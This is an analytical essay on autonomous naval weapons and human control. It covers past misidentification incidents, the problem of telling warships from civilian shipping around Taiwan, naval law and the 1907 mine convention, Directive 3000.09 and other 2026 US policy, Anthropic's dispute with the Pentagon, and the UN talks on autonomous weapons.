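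Navies can reduce some of these problems by rotating people off watch before their attention fades, having them identify targets by hand in regular drills, and inserting false tracks and failed identification signals into exercises. After *Vincennes*, Fogarty recommended flying some target drones along airliners' routes with civilian codes. These measures are cheap compared with a new combat system, but they take crew time, which was already short on *Gettysburg*.

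### Would more automation have prevented these accidents?

Work blames the *Vincennes* shootdown of Flight 655 on overloaded commanders and argues that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. Hilger writes in War on the Rocks that an algorithm could have recognised the flight as harmless by comparing it with airline schedules and past traffic, and that similar software could have recognised the Iraqi fighter's attack pattern in the *Stark* case.

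The argument for software that informs people is strong. *Vincennes* already had the correct altitude, and a large arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have stopped the false report within seconds. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended displaying altitude on the large screens, and Fogarty wanted the identification device to follow the selected aircraft automatically. On *Stark*, an alert that the fighter had turned towards the ship would have given the crew about two more minutes.

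Hilger's idea about schedules is less convincing. The crew of *Vincennes* had the airline schedule, and the identification operator looked at it when the aircraft appeared. Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late, and it was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor. A program that allowed delays of only 15 minutes would not have matched it either. A program that allowed an hour would have matched it, but would also have given an attacker a longer period in which to pose as an airliner. Someone has to set the allowed delay before knowing which aircraft it will be applied to.

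Critics of automation argue that automating a decision moves the error to whoever wrote the rule. The Tornado is their best example, because people who had never seen that aircraft on a display had chosen the criteria that made it look like a missile. An automatic mode might not have saved Flight 655 either. If the rule had been to attack any unidentified aircraft that came from that airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, it would also have fired, perhaps sooner than Rogers did. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

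A design error affects every ship that uses the system until someone finds it, as the Navy discovered with its identification software, but engineers can then correct it across the fleet. Crews' tendency to see what they expect has proved harder to correct. In 2024, a cruiser's crew mistook an aircraft for part of the attack they were expecting, as the crew of *Vincennes* had 36 years earlier.

The cases don't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Investigators study accidents, and nobody publishes a count of how often supervisors stop wrong launches. Only one of the five cases, the loss of the Navy jet in 2003, involved a weapon firing in automatic mode, so there is very little to compare. The cases do show that requiring a person's approval is weak protection when that person relies on the same faulty report as everyone else. They are much stronger evidence for giving crews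 an independent check, such as software that warns them when a target is climbing or sending a civilian code, than for removing the crew from the decision.

A battle between peer fleets would change the balance of risks. Suppose 48 missiles and 50 returning friendly aircraft approach a fleet, and the software mistakes one aircraft in 50 for a missile. Only one in 49 of its warnings would be false, compared with almost a third in the Patriot example, even though this software makes mistakes 200 times as often. A captain could reasonably let it fire at nearly everything it identified as a missile, because the fleet would lose more ships by checking each warning than it would save aircraft. The same setting would be reckless an hour later if the attack had ended and damaged jets were returning.

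Crews would therefore have to recognise when an attack had ended and switch back, which *Gettysburg*'s crew failed to do after facing only a few missiles and drones. The ship's data link and identification system had broken down without enemy interference. A peer navy would jam such systems, probably when the most aircraft were in the air.

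## Is it easier to tell targets from bystanders at sea?

When a person can't reliably check each attack, the number of wrong targets the weapon could find matters a great deal. Supporters of naval autonomy argue that the sea contains very few. Their argument is strong for the open ocean and even stronger for deep water, but much weaker for the waters around Taiwan, where a war between the United States and China would probably begin.

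### The case for the sea

A destroyer, about 150 metres long with military radars on its mast, is harder to disguise than a guerrilla, who can put on civilian clothes and walk into a market. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) argue in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that a weapon at sea has fewer objects to sort through than one on land, and that radar and sonar are better at separating warships from civilian ships than sensors on land are at sorting people. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, helped found a group that wants arms control for military robots, so his view that targets are easier to distinguish at sea carries some weight.

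The average density of merchant shipping supports the view that targets are easier to tell from bystanders at sea. *Waging warfare at sea* (Zeith, 2026) puts the world's merchant fleet at about 112,500 vessels of at least 100 gross tons. If all of them were at sea at once and evenly spread across the oceans, the 700-square-nautical-mile search area in the earlier missile example would contain less than one vessel.

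Naval law also makes it easier for a machine to identify a lawful target. On land, a commander has to consider who a person is and what they are doing. At sea, the target is the ship, and the people aboard generally share its status (McLaughlin, 2025, *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*). Software that correctly recognises an enemy frigate doesn't have to assess each sailor.

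The case that targets are easier to tell from bystanders at sea is strongest underwater. Sparrow and Lucas point out that few civilian submarines match a military one in size or sound, and that those few work mainly around oil rigs and seabed cables. A torpedo that attacks only large submerged targets in deep water therefore has almost no civilians to hit. It could still attack a neutral or friendly submarine.

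### The waters around Taiwan

Merchant ships are concentrated in certain waters. By common estimates, about a fifth of the world's seaborne trade by value passes through the Taiwan Strait, which is about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. Much of the traffic to and from China, Japan and South Korea also crosses the South China Sea.

A war would reduce this traffic. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commercial sailings to Ukrainian ports stopped almost at once, and shipowners would have similar reasons to avoid the strait. But some ships would pass east of Taiwan instead, where American warships might be operating. Taiwan also imports nearly all its energy, so it would want tankers to keep coming. And the traffic would take hours or days to clear, so the first salvo, which can decide a missile battle, might have to cross a sea still full of peacetime shipping.

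Most of these ships would probably belong to countries outside the war, and it is hard to tell which. Zeith, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that a ship's owners, crew and cargo often have little connection with the country whose flag it flies. A Greek company might own a container ship that flies the Liberian flag, employs Filipino sailors and carries Chinese and Japanese goods. A missile's sensors can measure the ship's hull but can't establish its flag, owner, crew or cargo.

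Fishing boats are even more numerous. Few look much like a destroyer, so an anti-ship missile should be able to reject most of them. The danger is greater with small explosive boats and drones used against small craft, because their targets may be the size of a trawler.

Some of the trawlers belong to China's maritime militia, whose crews fish or pose as fishermen but take orders from the state. In November 2026, Shephard reported record militia deployments in the South China Sea and a sighting east of Taiwan. The Belfer Center expects China to use the militia and coast guard to enforce a blockade that stops short of open fighting, with destroyers and frigates in support.

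Small coastal fishing boats have traditionally been exempt from attack, but they lose that protection if they help the enemy's forces. A militia trawler that reports an aircraft carrier's position may therefore be a lawful target, while an identical trawler beside it is not. The difference is what the crew is doing, which even a person with binoculars might not see. A navy has little reason to spend a three-million-dollar missile on a trawler, so the simplest safeguard is to forbid autonomous weapons from attacking anything that small.

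### False names and disguised warships

Larger merchant ships on international voyages must broadcast their name, position and course over a radio system called AIS. A weapon could leave alone any ship that identifies itself as civilian, though this may not be enough to tell targets from bystanders.

The lack of a tracking signal is weak evidence that a ship is hostile, because many civilian vessels don't broadcast one. Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels by satellite, estimated in 2024 that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. In a war, merchant captains might also switch off their transmitters to hide from both sides.

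A signal can also be false. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were tied up in Odesa. Operators can also misrepresent a ship's nationality. The International Maritime Organization adopted its first global guidelines on this only in 2026, according to CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse* (2026). If a navy programs its missiles to spare every ship that broadcasts a civilian signal, it will protect many bystanders, but an enemy warship could escape by broadcasting one.

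Warships have posed as merchant vessels for centuries. Naval law traditionally lets them fly a false flag until they open fire, although they may never pose as hospital ships. In November 1941, the German raider *Kormoran* pretended to be a Dutch merchant ship off Western Australia. When the Australian cruiser *Sydney* approached to check its identity, *Kormoran* opened fire at short range, and all 645 people aboard *Sydney* died. Taking a closer look is normally a good precaution, but it can be fatal if the ship being checked is an armed ship in disguise.

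Armed ships are becoming easier to disguise as civilian ones because missile launchers now fit inside shipping containers. In 2021, the US Navy fired a missile from a container on *Ranger*, an uncrewed vessel that began as a commercial supply ship. Software that compares hull shapes would probably classify such a vessel as civilian. If a navy programs its weapons to treat cargo ships as possible warships, it endangers the real cargo ships in the area.

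### What the law requires during an attack

The law on attacks includes three general duties. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means calling off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions are the steps an attacker takes to spare civilians, including cancelling the attack if it turns out to be aimed at the wrong target. Hospital ships, crews who surrender and people whose ships have sunk have additional protection.

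A commander can settle part of each duty before launch.

| Duty | What a commander can settle beforehand | What remains to be judged during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which types of warship to attack, and where | Whether the ship is really an enemy warship |
| Proportionality | How much civilian harm the target would justify | Whether a ferry or tanker has come close to it |
| Precautions | The weapon, time and search area | Whether there is now a reason to cancel |
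| Hospital ships | Which hulls the weapon must never attack | Whether the ship it has found is one of them |
| Surrender | How soon the weapon must stop attacking | Whether the crew has given up |
| The shipwrecked | Who will search for survivors | Whether people are in the water nearby |

If the link to the weapon has failed, only its software can make the judgements in the right-hand column. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders record their decisions in an "advance control directive" after studying the system in simulations, with fast events slowed down so that they can follow its choices. This would make the judgements in the left-hand column more careful, but it could not reveal that a ferry had changed course.

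The hardest disagreement about distinction concerns merchant ships. Kraska (2025) argues in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* that an attacker may treat trade that sustains the enemy's war effort as a military target. Kraska teaches at the US Naval War College, and this view is close to official American policy. The San Remo Manual, an influential guide that legal experts published in the 1990s, defines military targets more narrowly. Clapham (2026) objects that if carrying goods makes civilians part of the war, the distinction between civilians and military targets starts to disappear.

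The Belfer Center expects weapons without a communications link to contain their makers' interpretation of the law. On Kraska's view, an enemy tanker might be a target, but the attacker would need to know whose oil it carried, not just recognise its shape. Navies have traditionally found this out by stopping and boarding the ship. A missile can't do this, so it is a poor weapon against trade even under the more permissive rule.

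When judging proportionality, Kraska would count civilians near a target ship but not those aboard it. In January 1945, a Soviet submarine sank the German transport *Wilhelm Gustloff*, killing more than 9,000 people, including thousands of children. By Kraska's account, the ship was a lawful target because she was armed and carried about 1,000 naval personnel. A machine could apply this rule fairly easily, but only because the rule leaves out deaths like these, so the machine would not have to know who was aboard. McLaughlin notes that some lawyers would also count the civilian crew of a naval support ship, though they expect the military gain to usually outweigh the harm.

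Civilians can be close to targets at sea too. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked Syrian missile boats near the port of Latakia and sank two merchant ships anchored close to them. Kraska writes that if the sinkings were accidental, the proportionality test doesn't apply to them, because it covers only harm that the attacker expected. An officer who fires into an area without checking it might therefore expect less harm than one who looks first. The duty to take precautions has to prevent officers from avoiding the test in this way.

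Kraska argues that this duty is also looser at sea, where commanders must take "reasonable" precautions instead of all "feasible" ones. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty calls the naval standard only "a little less far-reaching". Zeith rejects the idea that the rules protecting civilians are looser at sea, and says several governments also reject it. Kraska's argument rests partly on the claim that naval attacks rarely endanger civilians, so it is weakest in a crowded strait.

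His examples of reasonable precautions include radioing a warning, boarding a suspicious ship and postponing an attack when neutral vessels come too close. A warning would reveal a long-range attack, and a missile can't board a ship. An uncrewed vessel could do more, because it can approach for a better look without risking a crew. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that the law may therefore require it to take more precautions, possibly even to wait for a person's permission. The main objection, which they also give, is that losing the vessel could endanger friendly sailors who depend on it.

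The risk of attacking a ship that has surrendered depends heavily on how long the weapon is active. Sparrow and Lucas write that if a crew surrenders after an enemy submarine has fired a torpedo, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. If an uncrewed vessel arrived two days later and attacked a ship showing a white flag, that would be much harder to excuse. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that ships might one day carry an electronic surrender beacon. Until then, the safest course is to limit autonomous attacks to a short period after launch. Even with that limit, later missiles in a salvo might hit a ship that the first had already left burning and helpless.

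Hospital ships are easier to protect because governments must give the enemy their names and descriptions in advance. A navy can store their shapes in a missile's library and mark them as ships the missile must never attack. The navy should not rely on the red crosses painted on their sides, because an infrared camera may not show them.

The law requires each side to take all possible measures to search for survivors after a battle. A missile can't rescue survivors, so this duty falls on the force that fired it. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that larger uncrewed vessels could carry inflatable rafts and locator beacons. These would take up space and might reveal a vessel's position, but they are among the few humanitarian measures that designers can add without better recognition software.

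### The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes

Contact mines explode when any ship touches them, so they strike without a person choosing the target. Governments first tried to regulate such weapons at a peace conference in The Hague in 1907, where Chinese delegates said that mines from the recent war between Russia and Japan had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them aboard fishing boats and coastal trading vessels.

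The resulting convention, which the U.S. Department of State publishes in full, made these demands:

- A free-floating mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it.
- An anchored mine had to become harmless if it broke loose, and a torpedo if it missed.
- Navies could not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships.
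- Navies that used anchored mines had to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they stopped watching the mines, they had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.
- After the war, each country had to do its utmost to remove its mines.

The rules limited where and for how long a mine could be dangerous, which engineers of the time could achieve. They did not require a mine to recognise what it hit.

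The convention worked badly as a treaty. It applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia is not among the signatories listed in the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), so the treaty did not bind anyone in the First World War. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only contact mines, not later types that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. Navies could easily evade its ban on mining trade routes by claiming a second purpose.

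The convention did better as a legal standard. According to the same history, it influenced customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 1986, the International Court of Justice cited the convention's principles when it ruled against the United States for mining waters off Nicaragua without warning shipping. The convention's rules on how mines are built were also the easiest to verify, because an inspector can test whether a mine disarms itself after an hour but can't test why a captain laid it.

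It is unclear whether these rules cover armed uncrewed vessels. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, ask whether such a craft is a warship, a torpedo or a mine. A drifting mine would have to become harmless an hour after its operator lost control, so a craft classed as one could not spend four days searching for targets on its own. As a warship, it would have broader rights but might have to recognise a surrender, as a crew would. Experts updating the San Remo Manual have not settled the question, and the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports considerable opposition among them to calling certain uncrewed craft warships.

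Sparrow and Lucas think armed uncrewed submarines strongly resemble drifting mines. The law restricts drifting mines because the danger can keep ships in port, even though any one mine is unlikely to hit any particular ship. The CAPTOR torpedo mine caused no great outcry, but it stayed in one place, attacked only submarines and never killed a civilian. A weapon that roamed the surface looking for ships might frighten merchant crews away even if it rarely made a mistake.

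### The same missile in two places

Suppose an officer fires the slow missile from the earlier example at a group of six warships 240 nautical miles away in the open ocean. Before the missile arrives, the warships can move 15 miles and a merchant ship at 20 knots can move 10. If a patrol aircraft sees no merchant ship within 25 miles of the group at launch, none can be inside the missile's search area when it arrives. The officer has then solved most of the problem of telling warships from merchant ships in advance, as long as the aircraft missed no ships and the missile stays inside the search area.

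In the Taiwan Strait, the officer making the same check would have to find a circle 50 miles across with no civilian vessels, in a channel about 70 miles wide. Such a circle would rarely exist, so the missile would have to distinguish targets from civilian vessels itself.

The table shows the chance that the missile attacks a civilian vessel. It uses the same method and invented error rates as the earlier example with merchant ships, in which the missile accepts a warship as a target 95 percent of the time and a civilian vessel 5 percent of the time. The open ocean case assumes one civilian vessel within reach, which the aircraft might have missed, and the strait case assumes 40.

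| What the missile is looking for | Open ocean | Busy strait |
|---|---|---|
| A group of six warships | under 1% | about 24% |
| A single warship | about 3% | about 59% |
| A single warship, with a tenth as many false matches | under 1% | about 10% |

A version of the missile that makes a tenth as many false matches is still more likely to attack a civilian vessel in the strait than the original version is in the open ocean. Real software would probably reject a small fishing boat more reliably than a large cargo ship, so the true risk depends on the mix of traffic.

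Firing from closer helps more than the better software does. From 60 miles, the search area is only about 44 square miles. At the same density of civilian vessels, it would contain two or three of them. The chance of hitting one while searching for a single warship would fall from 59 percent to between 5 and 8 percent. The officer would need a clear circle only about 12 miles across, which may exist for part of the day even in a busy strait. Missile batteries on Taiwan's west coast are close enough to much of the strait to fire this way. American ships trying to stay away from China's missiles would probably have to fire from much farther.

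## What counts as human control when no one approves each shot?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that choices made before launch can amount to human control even if nobody approves the attack itself. One such choice is to fire from 60 miles away instead of 240, which can protect more merchant ships than better recognition software does. Critics agree that these choices matter but want firmer limits on how far ahead a person can make them.

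### Limits a commander can set

A commander can restrict an autonomous weapon in five main ways before firing it. Each restriction makes a wrong attack less likely but gives some enemy ships a chance to escape.

| Limit | Loose setting | Tight setting | Military cost of the tight setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Any warship | One class of destroyer, with its military radar on | Frigates and silent destroyers escape |
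| Area | The whole area the target could have reached | The likeliest part of it | The target may be outside |
| Duration | Several days | Half an hour | The weapon cannot lie in wait |
| Number of attacks | Until the weapon runs out of missiles | One target, then wait for orders | Later targets escape if the enemy jams the link |
| Conditions for stopping | None | Break off if another vessel is close to the target | An enemy ship can shelter beside a tanker |

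Such limits are not new. Work writes that the US military deliberately restricted its autonomous weapons by target type, search area and search time.

Shrinking the permitted area protects merchant ships less if the commander doesn't know where the target is. In the earlier example, a missile searches for a destroyer among seven merchant ships in a 700-square-mile circle. If it can check every ship there, it has about an 80 percent chance of attacking the destroyer and a 17 percent chance of attacking a merchant ship. If the commander halves the area at random, those chances fall to 44 percent and 12 percent. Half the time, the destroyer is outside the permitted area, and any ship the missile attacks is a merchant ship.

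If scouts estimate an 80 percent chance that the destroyer is in one half of the area, limiting the missile to that half gives it a 70 percent chance of attacking the destroyer and a 10 percent chance of attacking a merchant ship. An area limit therefore works best when the fleet has good information, which a peer navy will try to keep from it.

Time limits reduce risk and usefulness more evenly. Suppose an armed uncrewed vessel waits beside a shipping lane, checks one merchant ship an hour and mistakes 5 percent of them for targets. If no enemy warship comes, it has a 26 percent chance of attacking a merchant ship within six hours and a 71 percent chance within a day. If enemy warships pass at random, averaging one a day, the chance that at least one passes is 22 percent in six hours and 63 percent in a day.

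A limit on the number of attacks contains the damage from a faulty entry in the target library, which might otherwise lead one vessel to sink several ferries. But the limit should apply to targets rather than missiles. The enemy fleet in Cowden's scenario can stop 36 missiles, and twelve uncrewed vessels with four missiles each could fire 48. If each vessel could fire only one missile before needing permission again, the fleet would stop all 12.

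Stopping conditions come closest to replacing a person who watches the attack, because they respond to what the weapon finds. They are also the easiest limits for an enemy to exploit. An enemy captain who learns that missiles break off near other ships has a reason to sail close to another ship. Navies would probably keep these conditions secret, making them harder for outsiders to check.

Even with all five limits, the commander chooses how much risk to accept without knowing exactly which ship the weapon will attack. Much of the argument over human control is about whether that choice is enough.

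### Work's case for a single decision

In 2021 Work proposed seven principles for using these weapons in combat. He argues mainly that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack can cover the automatic steps that follow. Only a person may start a sequence of actions that could kill, and switching on an autonomous weapon counts as starting one. The weapon may then find, classify and attack targets without further oversight, provided it stays within the limits its commanders have authorised. People remain responsible throughout, and must act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended and investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

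Work points out that nobody has required constant supervision even of unguided weapons. A gunner can't call back a shell, but few people would say the gunner has no control over it. The comparison supports Work only up to a point, because a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed, while a missile that searches for half an hour may attack a ship the officer who launched it did not know was there.

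He also warns that a blanket rule requiring real-time supervision could push commanders towards less precise weapons that harm more civilians. At sea, the likely alternative is a missile with a simpler seeker, like the Exocets that sank the *Atlantic Conveyor*. That risk is a good reason not to ban recognition software, but it doesn't show that a weapon with better software should search for longer.

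Work's principles set no maximum time between the human decision and the attack. He says the weapon's choice of target must be "tied directly" to the decision, but an uncrewed vessel that sinks a ship on the fourth day of a patrol could arguably meet that test. Another of his principles sets a stricter limit by requiring whoever authorises the weapon to have enough information about how it performs, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether noncombatants are in the area. An officer with a patrol aircraft overhead can know this for the next 30 minutes, but nobody can know it for the next four days in a busy strait.

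Together, the principles are stricter than the claim about a single decision suggests. But Work lets the military judge how much information is enough. He also writes that when a weapon's behaviour is uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty. Responsibility alone is a poor measure of control, because an officer can accept responsibility for sinking a ferry without having had any way to prevent it.

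### Where the critics part from Work

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The bans would cover unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that the restrictions include limits on target type, area, duration and scale, much like those in the table. It also wants effective human supervision and would confine these weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects.

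Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. Work describes a stricter view, held by some advocates, that control is meaningful only if a person can intervene and switch the weapon off at any step.

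A ban on weapons that target people would not affect most naval weapons. A destroyer may have 300 people aboard, but the software in a missile fired at it searches for a hull and a radar signal, and the law generally treats the crew as part of the target. The ban would affect a small drone that searched a deck or a life raft for human shapes.

Four cases show where the positions diverge, although only Work discusses weapons like these in detail, so the others' answers are partly inferred.

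- **A ship's gun in automatic mode.** Work accepts it, and the ICRC's restrictions would probably allow it too. The gun attacks objects close to the ship, and the crew can turn it off.
- **A missile sent after a group of warships in the open ocean.** Work and the ICRC could probably both accept this if scouts had checked for merchant ships and the search was short. Anyone who insists on being able to stop the weapon at every step would object as soon as jamming cut the link.
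- **The same missile in the Taiwan Strait.** The ICRC's recommendation would rule this out because civilian ships are present. Work would let a commander weigh the risk.
- **An uncrewed vessel that hunts for days without a link.** The ICRC would have good grounds for calling this unpredictable, since its user could not foresee what it would attack, or when and where. Work's principles don't forbid it outright, but his requirement for information makes it hard to justify.

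Both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons aimed at ships accept limits on targets, area and time. They disagree mainly about using these weapons in crowded waters or for long searches, and about whether a person must still be able to stop the weapon after launch. They also disagree about whether international law should fix the limits or commanders should set them case by case.

Of the rules discussed here, a requirement that a person can always intervene would have the largest military effect on attacks against a peer fleet, because the enemy could disable the weapon by jamming its communications. It is also the only rule that would protect a ferry that changed course unexpectedly. No technical solution can completely satisfy both concerns. Limiting the weapon to short searches in nearly empty water reduces the conflict because the person would have fewer reasons to intervene.

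### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop or on the loop. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because "control" might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. It quotes the American delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment. The record of supervision on warships supports that view. But an officer who decides hours before the shot doesn't necessarily exercise more judgment, because the officer then knows less about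 what the weapon will find.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on having reason to trust how the machine will perform. The directive relies heavily on indirect control through design, testing and training. It falls back on direct control when a weapon cannot finish an attack as its operator intended and must stop or request new input.

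The main safeguard for most autonomous weapons is senior review at the Department of Defense. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

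Before fielding, the reviewers must confirm, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- operators understand its limits and can activate and deactivate its functions;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- monitoring is in place to catch changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures;
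- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The directive requires new approval when a substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures falls outside the earlier approval. A missile approved for autonomous searches in the open Pacific might therefore need another review before a fleet could use it that way in the Taiwan Strait. This could be one of the directive's most useful provisions at sea if officials interpret "environment" to include shipping traffic.

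Several weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption for warships covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may select only objects as targets, not people, and an operator must be able to stop them "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Aegis and Phalanx fit this description in their defensive roles, but Phalanx may finish firing at a fast missile within two seconds, so its operator can realistically stop it from repeating a mistake but not from making the first one.

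A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. It does not mention sudden or massed attacks, so it might cover a gun that fires at an approaching boat. But someone has to supervise that gun over a link, which jamming can cut, whereas a destroyer's crew can supervise its weapons from aboard. Planners who want uncrewed vessels to defend themselves under jamming may therefore need senior approval that a crewed ship's defences do not require.

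The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A war against a peer could easily create such a need, perhaps while engineers were changing a weapon's software to recognise new decoys. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review, then seven years old, and notes that a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to say whether any had. The Pentagon may have built nothing that needed approval, classified its weapons as semi-autonomous, or kept the reviews secret. A later law requires annual reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of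 lethal autonomous weapons, which should let at least some legislators find out whether any have been reviewed.

Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticizes it for this, because the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The directive sets up a decision-making process, and its value depends on the people who run that process.

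The directive also leaves out software that recommends targets but does not control a weapon. A staff could use such software to choose target ships for a conventional missile without the directive's senior review, even if officers approved its suggestions almost automatically. CSIS's proposed wider definition would close this gap, but a very broad version could subject every map display and sensor network to review.

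### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's revised targeting manual goes further than the directive in describing what may come. It states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document is unclassified, but the military has not released it to the public, according to NDTV.

The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it states that automation does not replace human thinking. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for following the law, whatever tools they use.

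When Bloomberg asked about the manual, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". This is true in that commanders choose whether to use automated systems, but misleading if taken to mean that they decide on every shot, because Aegis and Phalanx can fire automatically.

The words "may require" make the passage a forecast, and the manual does not approve any weapon. But officers use doctrine to plan, so planners may start asking for weapons that fit it. For a fleet, the likely loss of communications is a better argument for letting a missile or vessel finish an attack alone than either reason in the manual. American policy already allows automatic defence when seconds matter, and saving a few minutes before a long-range attack often changes little.

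### What followed the 90-day order

President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive, but no new text had appeared publicly by early December. The White House had also ordered annual reviews and asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It did not specify whether the new text should loosen or tighten the senior review.

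The 2023 version seems to remain in force, although the Pentagon could have finished a new one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not the public.

On 30 September, before any change to the published policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, intended to expand the use of autonomous systems across the military. According to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon plans to test such systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat would provide evidence that staged exercises cannot, but any unintended attack there would have real victims. The announcement does not change the rule that a weapon requiring senior approval must normally get it before operational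 use.

A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, raises doubts about the Pentagon's capacity to oversee AI. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten positions by February (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

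The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles are guidance rather than binding rules. Even so, the findings are troubling for a policy that relies on indirect control, because commanders can't know whether the limits they set still work as intended if nobody monitors how the software performs after deployment.

Congress may put some of the policy into law. A bill that a Senate panel approved in 2026 refers to human judgment, would make some of the testing rules for fully autonomous weapons permanent, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to change than a directive, but the standard would be just as vague.

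### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies have also tried to limit military uses through their contracts. Anthropic, which supplied AI tools for American operations in Iran, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March 2026. C4ISRNET (2026) reported around the start of October that a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

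Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum supports that position by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or withhold an AI system that forces depend on. The government's argument is mainly about who should decide, so it does not settle whether the software is good enough. A government can reasonably refuse to let a supplier veto its wartime operations even if the supplier is right that its product is unreliable.

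The dispute has little direct relevance to missiles such as LRASM, and there is no public sign that they use Anthropic's models. It matters more for the software that helps staffs choose targets. A supplier's restrictions are a fragile form of human control, because the military can switch to a supplier that does not impose them.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed that a group of government experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. Anews reports that it could become a binding protocol, but governments have not decided whether it will.

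UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" because it leaves a treaty possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts can build on the elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference, but they have postponed the decision that would matter most to a navy.

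The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate. That law applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't limit how large an area a weapon may search or for how long.

China's position is less clear. The Harvard clinic listed China in 2023 among the countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding instrument. Yet China said at the talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these narrowly, as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that learned and expanded their own abilities. A missile with a recall signal or a fixed target library would not fit that description, so China could support such a ban and keep almost any naval weapon now in service.

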